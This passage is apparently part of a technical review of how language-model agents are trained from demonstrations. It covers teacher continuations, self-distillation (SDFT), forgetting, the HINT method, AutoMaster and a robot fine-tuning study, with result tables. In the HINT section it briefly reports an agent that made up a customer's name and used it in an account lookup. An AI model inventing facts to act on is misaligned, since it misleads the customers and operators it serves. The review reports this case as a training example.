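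The rule for choosing the handover step also affects which attempts enter the data. Lauffer and colleagues pick a step from 0 to 30 in advance and drop the attempt if the student finishes first. This keeps a 10-step student attempt about a third of the time and always keeps one that lasts beyond step 30. Attempts with loops tend to be long, so the rule probably overrepresents them before the filter removes the worst. Letting the student finish and then choosing one of its steps at random would give every attempt the same weight, but it requires a way to restore the environment to that step.

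### Comparison with reinforcement learning

The same study measured how much computing reinforcement learning needs to match a small amount of teaching. On 3,000 HotpotQA questions, a student with one teacher step per attempt improved from about 46 percent to 50.4 percent. Collecting the attempts, paying the teacher and retraining cost the equivalent of 0.37 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. Starting from the same student, the reinforcement learning method GRPO needed 1.67 hours to pass 50.4 percent, and its variant Dr. GRPO needed 2.09.

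The teacher's additional work accounts for only two minutes of the 0.37 hours, because the researchers converted its cost of 67 cents into machine time at 20 dollars an hour. The result therefore depends on access to a much larger model at a low price. Reinforcement learning used no teacher, only a check of each answer. The comparison covers the time to reach one level of accuracy, not the best result either method could achieve.

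On TB-Dev, an agent that cloned all 15,209 demonstrations and then trained with reinforcement learning on 760 tasks scored 16.7 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for three-step continuations. With three attempts at each of 70 tasks, the difference is about five successes in 210.

On-policy distillation did worse in ALFWorld than it had in software repair. A 0.6B student trained on the teacher's three-step continuations completed 77.2 percent of tasks in new rooms, using 0.67 processor-hours. Distillation raised completion from 71.5 percent to at most 72.9 percent, using 9.9 processor-hours. That is about 15 times as many processor-hours, but only about twice as many arithmetic operations. Much of the difference in time comes from processors waiting for new attempts between updates. The student trained on continuations also received 64 additional full demonstrations, so the continuations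 may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

Developers have begun to use such continuations as part of a larger training process. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) set out to build a 2.5-billion-parameter agent small enough for a phone. Their teacher completes tasks both from the beginning and from intermediate situations that the student has reached. The finished model solved 30.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified, but Zhao and colleagues also redesigned the earlier training, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's continuations.

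## Self-distillation: learning from the same model after it has seen the demonstration

On-policy distillation, as used for the software agents, needs a stronger model whose token probabilities are available. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the stronger model with a copy of the student that also has an expert demonstration in its prompt. The method, SDFT (Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning), relies on *in-context learning*, the ability of language models to follow an example in the prompt without changing their parameters.

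### How SDFT works

For a task $x$ with an expert demonstration $c$, one round of training goes as follows:

1. The student reads only the task and writes an answer $y$.
2. The teacher reads the task and the demonstration, followed by the student's answer.
3. At every token of that answer, the software compares the two models' probabilities for all possible next tokens.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
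5. The teacher's parameters then move a small distance towards the student's.

The teacher's prompt contains the question, the words "This is an example for a response to the question" and the demonstration. It ends with "Now answer with a response of your own, including the thinking process", which discourages copying. During training, the teacher only computes probabilities for text the student generates.

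The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The formula weights the differences by the student's probabilities, but Shenfeld and colleagues got better results by weighting them by the teacher's probabilities at each token, while still sampling the answers from the student.

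Suppose the agent is at the microwave with the cold mug. The demonstration continues with `heat mug 1 with microwave 1`, but the student writes `open microwave 1`. The probabilities for the first word might be:

| First word | Student | Teacher | Target in behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `heat` | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| `open` | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| `put` | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

With the teacher's weighting, the push on each word is proportional to the gap between the two models. It is 0.5 up for `heat`, 0.4 down for `open` and 0.1 down for `put`. Cloning would push `heat` up by 0.8 and keep pushing until its probability reached 1. After `open`, both models give `microwave` a high probability, so the push on the second word is close to zero.

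This example shows both reasons why SDFT keeps a model near its existing behaviour. The student trains on text it already writes, and the teacher is nearly the same model, so their predictions differ mainly where the demonstration matters. Cloning, by contrast, trains the student to reproduce everything in the demonstration, including choices that have nothing to do with the task, such as the expert's phrasing.

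Shenfeld and colleagues tested these claims on ToolAlpaca, where a model reads a description of some tools and a request and must write the right tool call. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 42 percent right on its own and 100 percent with the demonstration in its prompt. The demonstration contains the right call, so the perfect score mostly shows that the model can use it. The KL divergence from the original model is more informative. It was 0.68 nats for the teacher and 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

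### New skills and old ones

The main experiments trained the same model on chemistry questions, tool use or medical questions. The table gives its accuracy on the new skill and its average score on six general benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions. "Restoring" means a further round of distillation from the original model on general prompts after fine-tuning.

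| Training | Science, new | Science, old | Tool use, new | Tool use, old | Medicine, new | Medicine, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then restoring | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT did best on every new skill and lost at most one point on the old ones, while supervised fine-tuning lost between 5 and 12. More than half of the loss after science training came from IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. Supervised fine-tuning lowered that score from 74.3 to 35.3, and SDFT lowered it to 66.8.

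Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by its performance on the new skill, so a model given gentler supervised fine-tuning would have forgotten less, but probably also learned less. When they trained one model on the three skills in turn, supervised fine-tuning damaged each skill as soon as training on the next began, while SDFT preserved all three.

SDFT also taught the model new facts. After training on questions about natural disasters that happened after its knowledge cutoff, the model answered 89 percent of new questions fully correctly, compared with 80 percent after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, the scores were 98 and 80 percent. The original model could not answer any of these questions.

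The results depend on the student's own answers as well as the quality of the teacher. In tool use, fine-tuning on answers the teacher had written beat fine-tuning on the original demonstrations but did worse than SDFT. SDFT also kept its lead when each model had up to 128 attempts, so it doesn't seem to cause the loss of variety that filtering can.

The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and about four times as long, because the student generates new answers throughout training. The student can also pick up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher that is given a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevents this.

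The benefit of SDFT depends heavily on model size. On the science questions, SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but scored about 4 points higher with 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher with 14 billion. The smallest model was too poor at using demonstrations to be a good teacher. This comparison covers only one task and one family of models.

### Forgetting with expert and self-generated data

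Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that forgetting depends on when the training data was written as well as on which model wrote it. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in three ways: on correct answers by a 70-billion-parameter model, on correct answers that the model itself had written before training, and with reinforcement learning, which uses answers the model writes during training. Reinforcement learning caused little forgetting, while training on the model's own earlier answers caused much more for a similar gain on the new task. The larger model's answers caused the most forgetting, though they sometimes taught instruction following better than reinforcement learning did.

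Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting. Once training has changed the model, its original answers no longer represent what it would write. Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same performance on the new task, even with more passes.

The model's own text can also protect old abilities directly, if it covers them. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Before training, they had the model write from an empty prompt, which produced text like its original training data (a medical abstract, a piece on Cinderella, some Python code). During training, they penalised any change in the model's next-token probabilities on this text. This almost eliminated forgetting on tests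 of science and general knowledge.

Penalizing changes in the model's probabilities was again safer than training on fixed targets. When Marek and colleagues took the old-style text from another model's training data, the penalty still worked, but ordinary training on the same text increased forgetting. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn another unfamiliar distribution. On self-generated text, the two losses push in the same direction on average, but a single sampled token gives a noisier signal than the full set of probabilities.

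This kind of protection works only if the model has spare capacity. Small models that Marek and colleagues had trained on very large amounts of text could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English.

Self-distillation can also repair some forgetting after it has happened. In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026), SDFT raised a model's accuracy on a partly forgotten science skill by 6.5 points to 62.5 percent and improved its tool use by a point. Replaying the old science data raised science accuracy to 66.2 percent but made tool use slightly worse.

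### Models that reason at length

Self-distillation can harm a student that is good at working out solutions, because the teacher already has the solution in its prompt. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, applied self-distillation to five "thinking" models, which write long reasoning before they answer. They trained the models on mathematics problems, with full solutions in the teacher's prompt, and tested them on 90 competition problems with 16 attempts each. All five models got worse, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

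To find out what caused the decline, they trained one of the students, Qwen3-1.7B, with different teachers:

| Teacher | What the teacher reads besides the student's answer | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | The problem | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | The problem and the solution | 35.0 |
| A copy of the student | The problem and the solution | 30.8 |

The larger teacher helped, but not when its prompt included the solution. Giving it only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution.

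The teacher's probabilities suggest that accuracy dropped because the student learned to reconsider less often. A model that has the solution seldom needs to reconsider, so it gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "but". In one attempt that went on to reach the right answer, the informed teacher gave one "but" a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student had. Training with the larger informed teacher reduced the student's use of "wait" from 3.9 to 2.5 times per thousand tokens, while training with the uninformed teacher barely changed it. Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have proved that using these words less caused the drop in accuracy.

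These results seem to contradict one of Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, in which SDFT on medical questions raised the accuracy of the thinking model Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2 to 43.7 percent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5 percent. But their demonstrations contained no written reasoning, which makes them closer to the less harmful answer-only condition. The medical answers were also fairly short, at around 4,600 tokens. Kaur and colleagues found that their trained models matched or beat the originals when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and fell behind only when allowed 32,000 or more. Self-distillation may therefore suit tasks that need moderate reasoning but hurt performance on those that need a long search.

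### When the student is no longer where the demonstration is

In SDFT's experiments the model gives one answer per task, but an agent takes many steps, and its situation soon differs from the demonstration's. For example, if the student has already carried the cold mug to the cabinet, a teacher given the demonstration may still favour `heat mug 1 with microwave 1`, which does nothing because the microwave is across the room.

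Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* that this is a serious problem. They trained Qwen3-4B and varied what the teacher could read at each step. In their method, HINT, the model reads its finished attempt and writes a short diagnosis of each step. The teacher sees the diagnosis for the current step, the environment's response and the final outcome, but none of the later actions. The table shows success rates in percent.

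| Training | τ-bench, retail | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 21.8 |
| Teacher reads a successful demonstration | 22.5 | 17.4 |
| Teacher reads the environment's response | 30.4 | 37.5 |
| HINT | 34.9 | 68.8 |
| Cloning the corrected actions in the diagnoses | 29.1 | 46.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 33.2 | 65.0 |

With the full demonstration, the agent ended up worse than before training. The same happened with a larger, 30-billion-parameter model. HINT did slightly better than GRPO while using an eighth as many attempts per task, and the model's scores on general knowledge and instruction following barely changed.

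In one attempt, the agent made up a customer's name and used it to look up the account, and the tool returned a message that no such user was found. A teacher given only this message mostly lowers the probability of the made-up name. When the teacher is also given the diagnosis, it lowers the probability of using the lookup tool at all, because the agent should have asked the customer first.

One of the researchers checked 75 diagnoses and found about a third wrong or useless. A bad diagnosis does limited damage in HINT because it only shifts the teacher's probabilities for one step. When the agent was trained on the corrected actions as fixed targets, it learned the mistakes in them and performed much worse.

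According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company used this approach to train its commercial coding agent, with short hints at the steps where the agent had gone wrong. For example, if the agent called a tool that didn't exist, the hint in the teacher's prompt listed the available tools, and training changed the student's probabilities for that step only. Cursor also used reinforcement learning on whole attempts throughout this training.

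### AutoMaster: better demonstrations from the same teacher

Adding text to a teacher's prompt can also improve the demonstrations it writes. *AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a separate teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, and two smaller students, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. The students learn to imitate the teacher's trajectories, so this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, not self-distillation.

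A third model, GPT-6 Astra, runs the process:

1. It reads attempts by the teacher and the student on 1,000 training tasks, looking for bad habits and for useful behaviour that the teacher rarely shows.
2. It writes instructions, called skills, to change the teacher's behaviour, and tests them on a few tasks.
3. The teacher attempts more tasks with the skills in its prompt, and GPT-6 Astra selects 512 trajectories.
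4. The student trains on these, starting from its original parameters.
5. GPT-6 Astra reads the student's test scores and attempts and revises the skills or the selection. After five rounds, it chooses the best student.

In one task, the teacher had to repair a program that sometimes froze while processing records in parallel. Its repair worked with four workers whether or not it had the skills, but when it had the skills, it also tested the repair with one, two and eight workers. An outcome check would accept both trajectories, but the student can learn thorough testing only from the one produced with the skills.

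The table compares AutoMaster with cloning 512 randomly chosen successes that the same teacher achieved without skills. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has command-line tasks, BrowseComp requires difficult web searches, and Doc2Repo tests software engineering. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, except for Doc2Repo, where they are percentages of tests passed.

| Training | Terminal-Bench, 4B | Terminal-Bench, 9B | BrowseComp, 4B | BrowseComp, 9B | Doc2Repo, 4B | Doc2Repo, 9B |
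|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 25.5 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 21.4 | 33.4 |
| Cloning ordinary successes | 22.5 | 26.6 | 43.2 | 46.9 | 32.3 | 36.1 |
| AutoMaster | 28.1 | 35.6 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 33.7 | 40.8 |

The largest gain, for the 9B student on Terminal-Bench, amounts to solving eight more of the 89 tasks. The 4B student's gains on BrowseComp and Doc2Repo are small and could be due to chance. Both the skills and the selection contributed, since removing either lowered the average score in all six cases. For the 4B student on Terminal-Bench, using either one alone did worse than cloning ordinary successes.

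The comparison favours AutoMaster because it revised its data after seeing results on the test benchmarks and kept the best of five students, while ordinary cloning got one try. This can't explain all of the improvement, because the 9B student beat ordinary cloning on every benchmark in every round, including the first, which came before any benchmark feedback.

Chen and colleagues also found that keeping the skills in the student's prompt during training raised the average score by 2.2 to 4.0 points compared with removing them, even though the student never gets them at test time. The teacher's reasoning sometimes refers to the skills, so a student that can't see them has to learn to mention rules that aren't in its prompt. Early Experience had a similar problem with explanations that mentioned results the agent hadn't yet seen.

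### When staying close helps

In one robot study, training on narrow expert data erased some of a model's abilities, and adding the model's own failed attempts preserved them. Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, started with a general robot model that couldn't grasp objects on their robot, though it usually reached for the right one. In 25 percent of trials it also moved on towards the container where the object belonged. After training on 30 expert demonstrations of picking up cubes, it picked them up in 65 percent of trials but never moved towards a container or placed an object successfully. Garg and colleagues then added the original model's own attempts at picking and placing to the expert data. None of those attempts had achieved a grasp, but the new model placed objects successfully in 55 percent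 of trials. Its success at picking up cubes rose to 90 percent, and in a separate experiment on inserting gears, success rose from 40 to 90 percent. The model's attempts preserved its movements and its attention to instructions, while the expert demonstrations taught it to grasp. The attempts still had to be reasonably good, because in another test, adding badly filtered ones made the robot perform worse than training on expert data alone.

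Staying close to existing behaviour helps when the model already has most of the skills the task needs and the missing part is small or easy to learn from an example. It also helps when the same model has to keep doing other work. But if the existing behaviour is itself the problem, staying close to it preserves the problem, as happened with the software agents that learned from their own successful but repetitive attempts.

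How much a model can learn through self-distillation depends on how well it can use the demonstration in its prompt. The disaster questions were entirely new to the model, but it could read and use the answers, so it could still serve as the teacher. The 3-billion-parameter model couldn't make good use of science demonstrations that had been enough for larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step, because this requires writing differently from the first token, and a demonstration in the prompt didn't change the teacher's output enough.

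A second limit is that the student trains only on text it writes itself. Because the loss compares probabilities for all possible tokens, the student can learn to write `heat` without ever having tried it, which is impossible with rejection sampling. But it can't be trained on what should follow `heat` until it starts to write that word. The student therefore has to learn a long, unfamiliar procedure roughly in order, and it may never reach the later steps if it keeps failing at an early one.

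Uemura and Suzuki (2026) analysed this mathematically in *Learning without Overwriting*. They model reasoning as a walk through a network in which most steps are easy and a few are difficult. The teacher gets hints about only the difficult steps, so self-distillation changes the student's choices at those steps and leaves the others alone. Supervised fine-tuning changes every step on the demonstrated path, including easy steps that other tasks rely on. The proof assumes that the original model usually reaches the difficult steps and gives each of them at least a small probability. Steps in parts of the network that the original model never visits can remain unlearned even after the model solves the task from its usual starting point.

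An expert's trajectories don't have this limit, because they contain the later steps whether or not the student can reach them. The 4B student in AutoMaster gained almost ten points on BrowseComp by imitating ordinary successful trajectories from a much stronger model. Demonstrations are the better starting point for behaviour that the student can't produce even when shown an example. Replaying the student's own text during training can limit what it forgets.
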